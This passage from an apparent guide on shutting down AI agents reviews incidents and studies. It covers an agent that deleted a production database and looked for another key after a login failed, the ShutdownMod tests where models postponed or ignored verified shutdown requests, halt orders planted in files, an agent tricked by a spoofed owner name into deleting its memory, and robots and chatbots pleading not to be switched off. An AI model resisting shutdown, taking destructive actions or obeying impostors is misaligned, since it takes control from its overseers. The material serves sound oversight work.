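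Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only about nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of the bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting firm's own account, Railway later recovered all the data.

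Nobody can notice, decide and act in nine seconds, so no arrangement of stop authority could have helped, but a less powerful key might have. Crane had created the key involved to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases. Crane complains that Railway did not let customers limit a key to particular operations. Abdelwahab answers that customers could limit a key to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating keys did not make this choice obvious. Those limits control only where a key works, so a key for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's data.

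A delay before deletions became permanent would also have helped, because Crane's ten minutes would then have been more than enough. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly had no such period. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48 hours now apply to both.

When a login failed, the PocketOS agent looked for another key. A team's own agent may do the same if the engineer revokes its keys while the harness is still running, so anyone who can both end the process and revoke the keys should end the process first. A finance manager who can only freeze the payment account should still do so immediately, because waiting for the engineer is riskier.

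Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had far longer than nine seconds to stop its system but still could not do so in time. The US market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), sets out findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. In July 2012 a technician installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but not the eighth. On 1 August the eighth server ran obsolete code that did not register when an order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

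From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the obsolete code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

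The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running the obsolete code too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had none, so its staff attempted a repair when they should have disconnected the system.

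The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. The combined $6.65 billion averages roughly $2.5 million a second, and at that pace a working limit would have tripped within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

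The faster a system can do damage, the more people have to decide in advance about when to stop it. Suppose a bug makes the example company's agent pay a €50 refund every second. If an operator takes two minutes to notice and press the button, the agent pays out €6,000. If the payment service caps refunds at €500 an hour, the loss in the first hour is €500, even if the operator is asleep. The cap has to be set in the payment service or in software that the agent cannot change. The agent might not follow a limit written only in its instructions, just as Lemkin's agent did not follow his freeze.

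### What EU rules require of trading firms

Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

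The regulation also requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, either be able to use the kill function themselves or be in direct contact at all times with someone who can. This gives people outside the trading desk a way to have the system stopped. For the finance manager at the example company, the equivalent would be access to the button or a phone number that somebody always answers.

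Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because orders became trades almost at once and new ones kept coming. The regulation's requirement that a trading system switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions fits that failure better. The system must then stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

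A related regulation requires trading venues to have their own kill function, which they can use at a firm's request when the firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. The example company could ask its payment service whether it offers anything similar and how quickly someone answers at night.

### Shutdown requests to seven models

Many teams would stop an agent by telling it to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such a request. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two standard sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents.

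Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or conversations from each collection, making six kinds of request at ten points in each task or conversation, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests were a direct order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production outage, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget. A model could stop, postpone or refuse, and it could first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. They counted it as a failure if the model postponed, refused or went on working.

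When models could check a stop request's signature, they failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its completed repair was still "unsubmitted". Failure rates also varied with the wording of the request. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop after 18% of direct orders in the developers' conversations, while requests that cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections.

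In earlier runs, the researchers sent the same six requests as plain text, with no way to verify the sender. Across the two sets of software tasks, the failure rate was about 12%, compared with about 2% when the requests were signed. In 77% of the failures with plain text, the model carried on with the task without refusing or postponing, so a monitor that watched only for refusals would have missed most of them. The earlier runs also lacked a named operator and a reminder that the model could check, so the signature may not account for the whole difference.

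Biyani and colleagues then hid the overseer's emergency halt inside files and database results that the models read while working. Anyone able to edit a file could have put it there, so the right response was to ignore it. They planted 32 such requests for each model, again without a signature check. The table compares the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop on a genuine request, with verification | Failed to stop on a genuine request, without verification | Stopped on a planted request |
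|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without verification, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey planted ones. Both kinds of request reach a model as text, and without a signature it can judge them only by their wording and position. A model that stops for anything resembling an order will obey impostors as well as the operator, while one that treats unexpected orders as suspicious will resist both. A team faces the same trade-off between missed stops and false stops when it decides how many people may stop the agent. DeepSeek did fairly well on both measures, so the trade-off is only a tendency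 across the seven models. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted request, and its failures on genuine ones dropped from 23% to none once a signature let it check the sender.

These tests recorded only a model's next response. The researchers blocked any commands the models tried to run, and a reply agreeing to terminate did not show that a process would end and stay ended. All the tasks involved software, so rates could be very different for an agent that answers customers. The tests also could not detect an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop. Biyani and colleagues note that other researchers have also found that some frontier models resist shutdown.

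### An agent that obeyed a stranger

Ash, one of Shapira and colleagues' agents, took instructions from its owner, Chris, through the chat service Discord. One of the researchers fooled Ash just by changing their display name to "Chris" and asking for privileged actions. Ash did detect the trick in the channel where it and the researcher had already been talking, because Discord gives each account a permanent number that doesn't depend on its display name.

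The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier suspicious requests and accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed instructions to shut down the system, delete the files holding its memory and settings, and transfer administrative access.

Anyone who wanted to disrupt the example company could try the same thing with the founder's name. A false stop on a busy Saturday would be expensive, and losing control of the agent would be worse. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on services that have such numbers. More generally, the agent should not decide who its owner is. The button can require a login, which ordinary software checks the same way every time.

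### Stopping the agent without its cooperation

A stop has to work even if the agent never reads the order, doubts it or tries to finish its task first. Ending the process, revoking a key and freezing a payment account all work in these cases because other software carries them out. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could get around an attempt to halt it, which is a reason to keep at least one of these controls, such as the account freeze, with a firm whose systems the agent cannot alter.

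Asking the agent to stop is still useful as a first step, since it may be able to finish a database change cleanly. The script behind the button could send the request, wait ten seconds and then end the process whatever the reply. If the agent is deleting records, the operator should be able to skip the wait.

### A timed drill

The company can test its shutdown procedure with a timed drill. The engineer sets up a copy of the agent with invented customers and a test payment account, and gives it one sub-agent, one scheduled job and one queued email. The copy starts paying duplicate refunds at a time the operators do not know in advance. The operator on duty has to stop it from home, without the engineer's help and without relying on a message to the agent.

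The team should record when the first duplicate went out, when the operator noticed it, when the operator pressed the button and when the agent last acted. Suppose these times are 8:00, 8:06, 8:07 and 8:37 p.m. The operator took six minutes to notice the duplicate, so the team needs a better alert. The agent was still acting half an hour after the operator pressed the button, which suggests that the stop command did not cancel the scheduled job. The team would have missed this if it had ended the drill at 8:10, so the drill should run until after the next scheduled job is due. Someone should also try each revoked key to confirm that it no longer works.

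The company should repeat the shutdown drill whenever the agent gets a new tool or someone joins the rota, because the tool's key may be missing from the list of keys to revoke, or the new operator may not have a login. At least one repeat should be run with access to the model's vendor blocked, to check that the stop script doesn't depend on the agent it is meant to stop.

A drill can also cause an accident. In October 2011, ten months before its trading controls failed, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery using invented data. One of its desks mistakenly kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The example company should keep the copy's keys separate from the real agent's and list everything the drill creates. Someone other than the engineer should confirm that everything on the list is gone before the real agent runs again.

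## How trust and past investment delay a stop

Operators know that a fault is coming in a drill, but they have no reason to expect one after months in which the agent has paid refunds correctly. A good record leads people to check less, and owners who have put effort into the agent are slow to believe it has failed. Either can delay a stop even when everyone has the authority and access to make one.

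### What a good record justifies

Checking less is often sensible. If it takes two minutes to check a refund and the agent gets one in a thousand wrong, checking every refund takes about 33 hours for each error found, which is far too long for errors of €50.

Trust is justified when it matches the agent's reliability, which a team learns about mainly from the cases it has checked. If the operators check 1,000 refunds and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If they check only the first 200 and find no errors, that upper limit stays at about 1.5%, however many more refunds the agent pays. Complaints add little evidence, because customers seldom complain about being paid twice. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same. If the payment service changes how it confirms payments, the old record is weak evidence of how reliable the agent will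 be after the change.

People can trust a system more than this evidence justifies in two ways. Complacency means checking a reliable system too little, as when nobody at the company opens the refund log. With automation bias, an operator who does open the log might see two refunds for one order and still accept the agent's note that the customer returned two items. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems to how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also describes the opposite mistake, disuse, in which people ignore a useful system, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

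### What people miss when they supervise an agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent while it wrote six short Python functions. Two functions were correct. Two had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent.

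Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A founder who asks an operator "are you sure it's fine?" will therefore learn little from the answer. Time spent on the task was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time repairing it.

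A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that one visible failure will keep a team alert for months.

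After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects participants caught then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. The company could give similar feedback with little effort by having the finance manager compare the operators' checks with the bank statement each week and tell them what they missed.

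The experiment lasted one session, so it cannot show how months of good service affect users. In separate interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one of 12 regular AI users said that once the system was clearly doing a good job, "then I become mindless".

The effort that oversight takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current agents make supervision harder than necessary because they present a long and varied stream of information in a form that suits the system rather than its supervisor. For example, an operator is more likely to catch a double refund on a page that shows the order, return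 and payment side by side than in a long log.

People sometimes trust AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern among teams answering questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

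In both studies, however, people had formed their own answer before they saw the AI's. An operator usually sees a refund that the agent has already paid. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The operator on duty could do this for 20 randomly chosen refunds a day, working out from the return record what the customer is owed before looking at what the agent paid. If a fault affects 5% of refunds, one day's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one bad refund, and two days' samples have an 87% chance.

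### Whether a group catches more AI errors

In the Berlin experiments, people monitoring in pairs did no better than one person alone unless they expected individual feedback, so a colleague may not make up for one person's inattention. Research on AI advice suggests that pooling judgements helps when people make different mistakes.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, combined individuals' answers into committees. People working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on their own and 70.5% as committees. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6%, so shared errors removed almost two thirds of the possible gain. People who had AI help while diagnosing shared fewer errors and gained more from having their answers combined.

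That result counts against a common worry, described in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), that a flawed AI will mislead several operators in the same way. But the result and the worry can both be right, because good advice may correct mistakes that many people make, while a systematic fault leads everyone to make the same new mistake, as a misleading shared dashboard would.

Operators can also mislead one another. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting tournament in which teammates could see each other's forecasts. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so the link could have another cause. Still, it is another reason for the operators to record their checks separately, even if they train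 together.

A second AI is a doubtful substitute for a second person. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had two AI advisers. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. When one adviser agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. If the company added an agent to check the first agent's refunds and both overlooked a fault, the second agent's agreement could make the team more confident that nothing was wrong.

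### Why founders and builders persist

Even after someone notices a problem, the people who chose or built the agent may resist stopping it. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, list several reasons why past investment keeps people on a failing course. People want to justify the choice to themselves and to others, they give more weight to evidence that supports it, and they take risks to avoid accepting a loss. The tendency is stronger when the person made the original choice, when more has been spent, and when the person can blame an outside event.

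Barry Staw, who in 1976 ran the first well-known experiments on how past investment keeps people committed to a failing course, had watched it happen to his father. Chatman and Flynn (2005), in *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research*, recount that Staw's father started a successful chain of discount stores in California. When larger chains began to drive out the small ones, he put his earlier earnings into saving the business, and lost it along with nearly all his life savings.

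At the example company, the engineer may have spent three months building the agent, and the founder may have told investors that it would save the company from hiring two people. When the double refunds appear, both can blame the payment service, which was slow that morning. This explanation may be true, but the agent will still issue double refunds the next time the service is slow.

### Changing the decision-maker or fixing the rule

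Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, showed senior executives a product launch that had gone wrong and asked whether to continue. Between 45% and 100% chose to continue, depending on the conditions, although all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop. The researchers then tested five remedies. Better information helped little. Asking managers to write their own stopping rule at launch also helped little, and some ignored the rule they had written.

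The two most effective remedies were committing managers to a predetermined rule at launch and bringing in a new decision-maker when it was time to choose. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better, but neither remedy eliminated the bias.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) helps explain why bringing in a new person is only a partial solution. The researchers gave 142 business students and managers a case about launching an improved valve. Some made the launch decision and were told that success would speed their careers. Others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who decided. Everyone who continued to the second stage then learned that the product had an unfixable production problem and that selling the equipment would bring in more than carrying on.

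Of the 130 people in the analysis, 68 (52%) carried on anyway. Those who had made the first decision were more likely to do so, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for people's beliefs about the product's prospects. Early optimism affected how people interpreted the bad news, whether or not they had made the launch decision. This was one laboratory study, and even the less involved group had thought hard about the launch. It still suggests that an operator who has admired the agent for months could be nearly as reluctant to stop it as the engineer.

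People may also stick with a close colleague's failing decision. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) reports three experiments, each with 33 to 55 students, in which participants took over from someone whose choice had turned out badly. They committed more to that choice if they had first imagined the other person's point of view, or had merely written about a time they worked with others. In a company of five, everyone has worked with the engineer, so nobody is a true outsider.

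Evidence from real organisations comes mostly from banks, where managers must decide when to give up on a loan. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted that a bank would set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Losses did not predict turnover, which counts against the explanation that bad loans were driving managers out. But new managers can blame early losses on their predecessors, so more write-offs do not prove that the new managers judged the loans better.

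### The case for listening to the builder

A newcomer may stop too much. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) studied 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks. The old chief executives retired at a fixed age, so the banks' performance did not cause the changes. In a new chief's first quarter, provisions for bad loans rose by 8.5% relative to income. Lending fell by 7% over the transition year, and share prices fell by 1.7% around the announcement of the new chief's results.

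The extra provisions did predict later bad loans, so the new chiefs were doing more than cleaning up the accounts. But Sarkar and colleagues found no evidence that lending fell because the chiefs ended hopeless loans. They conclude that new chiefs knew too little about their banks' risks and cut back to protect themselves. A finance manager who does not understand the agent could likewise freeze everything, because nobody will blame them for caution.

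The engineer may know that the double refunds come from slow confirmations and that customer messages are unaffected. The team could then pause only refunds instead of shutting down the whole system. The engineer might also recognize that an odd-looking fault is worse than it seems, for example because the same code edits customer records.

The original decision-maker can also do better than a newcomer if the first decision was explicitly provisional. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a "real option", an initial investment that postpones the choice to continue until more is known. People who had made that decision took later bad news more seriously and escalated their commitment less, so keeping them was better than replacing them. A founder could get some of this benefit by launching the agent as a three-month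 trial with a written test for continuing.

How much the engineer's bias matters depends on how disruptive the stop would be. Suppose five double refunds in a morning are 500 times as likely if the agent is faulty as if it is not. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of a fault should now put it at 83%. The engineer, who tested the code, might have started at 0.1% and should now put it at 33%. That lower estimate reflects only relevant knowledge. But if the engineer also explains away the double refunds, treating them as only 50 times as likely under a fault, the estimate drops to 5%.

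If a missed fault costs M and a needless stop costs F, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above F ÷ (M + F). With the earlier figures of €10,000 for a missed fault and €50 for a needless pause, that threshold is 0.5%, low enough that even the biased engineer should pause the agent. A needless shutdown costs €1,000, which raises the threshold to 9%, high enough for the bias to change the decision.

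The useful question is whether the risk of a fault justifies pausing the agent for an hour. An engineer who asks only whether the agent is really broken will answer no when the chance is 5%, and leave it running. The evidence therefore supports taking sole authority to stop the agent away from its builder, but not ignoring the builder's advice. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers studied products and loans that people reconsider over months, and no one in their experiments had to stop an AI agent within minutes.

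### Thresholds for the example company

The company can combine a fixed rule with a different decision-maker. Before launch, the engineer lists the failures that matter and explains how each would show up. The finance manager, who did not build the agent, sets the threshold for each, and the founder approves them. Nobody may loosen a threshold while the team is investigating a fault.

| Trigger | Who acts | What the engineer does |
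|---|---|---|
| Two refunds for the same returned item in one day | The operator on duty pauses refunds | Advises whether messages and database edits can continue |
| Two wrong refunds in the daily sample of 20 | The operator on duty pauses refunds | Looks for a common cause |
| A customer record changed without a request | The operator on duty pauses the whole agent | Checks which other records changed |
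| No known cause by the end of the next working day | An operator and the finance manager decide whether to shut the agent down | Presents the case for repairing it |

The triggers define when the person on duty must pause the agent. Anyone, including the engineer, may pause it earlier on weaker evidence, and a restart still needs two people.

People may try to stay below a threshold by changing how they count. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on commitment* that closer monitoring and new decision-makers reduced escalation in commercial lending. However, some lenders avoided intervention by resisting downgrades of risky borrowers, and then committed more to them. The engineer could similarly record a duplicate as a "customer error". An operator should therefore count duplicates from the payment service's records, and the engineer should need the operator's agreement to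 reclassify one.

The arrangement will cause some needless pauses, as the bank evidence suggests. The finance manager can review the triggers every three months and raise the threshold for any that keeps stopping an agent that is working properly.

### When nobody can do the work by hand

A team that relies on an agent for long enough may lose the ability to work without it. Duffus and May warn that managers at banks will not switch off a system they cannot replace, and the same applies here. Suppose the operators have forgotten how to process refunds, and one of them joined after the agent took over. A needless shutdown might then cost €4,000 instead of €1,000. On the formula above, the team would have to be 29% sure of a fault before shutting the agent down, instead of 9%. The team would have a sound financial reason to tolerate more risk, even though the agent was no safer.

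Lost skill may also make faults harder to notice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-rated beginners at Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so it may be a poor substitute for skill in the work itself.

In classic work on the "ironies of automation", Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work removes the experience people need when the automation fails. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one AI user said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". This is one person's impression, and the experiment was too short to measure a decline.

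AI does not always weaken skill. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who trained with AI help and then worked without it were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who never had help. But the people who had help were practising diagnosis while the AI advised them, whereas the company's operators get no practice at refunds if the agent handles every one.

The company could pause the agent's refunds for one morning a month and have operators process them by hand, following the written instructions. At €50 an hour, a four-hour session would cost about €200. Each operator should take a turn, including anyone who joined after the agent, and someone should time each refund. If a refund takes four minutes in January and eleven in June, the company can rewrite the instructions or practise more often before it has to shut the agent down for a real fault.

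## How emotional attachment affects the decision to shut down

Even an operator who can process refunds by hand may not want to stop the agent, because they have grown fond of it. Suppose the operators at the example company have named it Pip and read its conversations all day, and one of them types "good morning" to it. When the double refunds appear, that operator has to switch off an agent they are fond of.

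### Four reasons for leaving an agent on

Emotional attachment is an affectionate bond with a system that makes its loss or harm distressing. An attached operator may be reluctant to shut down the agent because they would miss it, but three other motives can look the same to a colleague. An operator may give in to a message from the agent asking to stay on, even if they hadn't cared about it before. They may depend on the agent to get through Saturday's messages. Or they may have concluded, after some thought, that it is wrong to shut down a system that might have feelings.

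Dependence on Pip and fondness for it call for different responses. Written instructions for manual refunds help an operator who depends on Pip, but not one who would miss it. An identical replacement would satisfy the operator who depends on Pip, but it might offend someone who is fond of it.

Moral objections to a shutdown are the easiest to confuse with affection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agency, such as planning and acting, from experience, such as feeling pain or pleasure. An operator who admires how Pip handles complaints has seen evidence of agency, but that does not show that Pip would suffer from being off. A rough check is whether the operator would raise the same objection to shutting down an equally capable agent that was rude to them.

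### Experiments on switching off a robot

IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind for about eight minutes with advice from a robot called iCat. The researchers varied whether its suggestions were clever or poor, and whether it offered them politely or insisted on its turn. A voice on an intercom then told participants to switch the robot off and said this would "erase all of its memory and personality forever". The robot began to beg. Participants hesitated for 34.5 seconds on average when the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither.

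*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which people had to switch off a robot that begged them not to. All of them eventually did, but they took longer when the robot was cleverer and kinder. The begging cannot explain this difference, because the robot begged whatever its personality. Bartneck and colleagues thought people hesitated because the cleverer, kinder robot seemed more alive.

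*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports a German experiment on the effect of a robot's plea to stay on. In the experiment, 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Some met a chatty version that told jokes and described its tastes, while others met one that only recorded their answers and moved on. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot immediately protested that it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

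Of the 43 people who heard the robot protest being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot did not protest. Making the robot chatty did not significantly change the decision. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight wrote that they felt sorry for it, and six that they did not want to act against its will. A few gave reasons unrelated to sympathy, such as fear of doing something wrong.

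The table shows how long the others waited before trying to switch it off.

| Earlier conversation | Silent robot | Protesting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty and personal | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Task-focused | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

People took longest, on average, to switch off a businesslike robot that suddenly expressed fear. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine, so they needed time to make sense of it. The waits in that group varied widely, so a few slow people may have raised the average. The times also leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, and the outburst may have moved those people most.

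Participants who had met the chatty robot liked it more, and liking it more was associated with more stress after the decision but did not explain how long they hesitated. In this experiment, the robot's plea made people less likely to switch it off.

In these older studies, individuals decided alone about a robot they had just met, and nothing bad happened if it stayed on. Horstmann and colleagues also told people they were free to choose whether to switch the robot off. An operator who can see money leaving the company's account has a reason to act that those students lacked.

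Őrsi and colleagues' experiment was closer to a workplace because participants were told beforehand to switch the robot off when the task ended. The robot then asked all 106 of them not to, and 33% left it on despite the experimenter's instruction. People with positive attitudes towards robots, and those who became tense at the request, were more likely to comply with it. Participants given a higher position than the robot in the task refused faster than others. The experiment had no group in which the robot made no plea, so it cannot show how many people would have left it on anyway, though almost nobody did so without a plea in the German study.

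Even the quickest group in this work hesitated for about eight seconds on average, according to Őrsi's doctoral thesis, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*. A delay of eight or even thirty seconds would rarely matter at the example company, but refusing to press the button would. In the Saturday-night example, an operator who noticed the duplicates at 11 p.m. and left the agent running until the founder woke at 7 a.m. would cost the company another €2,400.

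### How reluctance affects each arrangement

The earlier error formulas used a 60% chance that each person catches a real fault. If one in three people who notice a fault cannot bring themselves to act, the chance that each person notices a fault and acts on it falls to 40%.

| Who can stop the agent | Faults stopped, no reluctance | Faults stopped, one in three refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 60% | 40% |
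| Any one of five | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| Any two of five | 91.3% | 66.3% |
| Two named people who must agree | 36% | 16% |

Emotional attachment does the least harm when any team member can shut the system down alone, because the team needs only one person who notices the fault and is willing to act. It does more harm when two people must agree, since one reluctant colleague can block the shutdown.

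This assumes that each person's reluctance is independent of the others', which is doubtful in a team that shares jokes about Pip. If the whole team had a one in three chance of refusing together, "any one of five" would stop only 66% of faults. The refusal rate comes from a study of students and a talking robot, so the table illustrates the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

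### Pleas and bonds without a body

Pip has no face or voice, but text can also keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested companion apps, which offer conversation and friendship. The researchers sent each app a few messages followed by a goodbye, then examined 1,200 of the replies. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

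Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* reports that in a separate experiment with 3,300 adults, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed in the chat five times longer on average than after a neutral farewell, though some found the replies clingy. Leaving a chat is a much smaller act than shutting down an agent, and annoyance or curiosity can also keep someone typing. Still, the result suggests that a plea can delay people even without a robot's voice.

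A work agent could have a similar effect without anyone designing it to. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, one model postponed a verified shutdown because its repair was still "unsubmitted". An operator who reads that Pip is "just finishing Mrs Jansen's refund" may wait, out of courtesy or because waiting seems sensible.

Longer contact can create a bond even when the system never pleads. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model internally to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them. They measured separation distress by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended.

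Distress was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. It rose in every group over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people came to find the warm versions less engaging. At the end, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

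People did not find the warmer versions more helpful. If this result carries over to customer service, the company could give Pip a plainer tone without making it less useful. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. Nobody in the trial had to stop a faulty system, so it did not test whether attachment delays a shutdown.

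### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English tweets with that hashtag, posted on X between 6 and 14 August.

About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by treating the model as a friend or companion. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as having built a working routine around it. Ninety-three posts expressed both, which is almost half of the posts about dependence. One user called the model "my partner in my creative business" and described its removal as a huge blow to it. If a founder asks an operator whether they need Pip or just like it, the operator may truthfully answer that it is both.

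About two thirds of the posts expressed neither. Many users objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai calls this a key catalyst for the protest. The data are observational, so they can show that complaints about lost choice and talk of users' rights appeared together, but not that one caused the other.

The percentages are shares of posts, which came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four posts per account. People who use a protest hashtag are also more likely to be upset than other users, and may exaggerate for an audience. The study therefore cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users were attached to the model.

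How common attachment appears to be depends heavily on whose posts are sampled. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) coded 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the sample was small, came mostly from X, and may have included different kinds of users in each language.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users' attachment and dependence had helped delay the withdrawal by about six months.

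OpenAI was replacing a working product, not stopping a faulty one. Naito nevertheless argues that attachment shortens the period in which a provider can easily change a system, including for safety reasons. That pressure could build faster in a team of five than in a large company, because two upset operators are 40% of the staff and would have to do Pip's work.

### Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots

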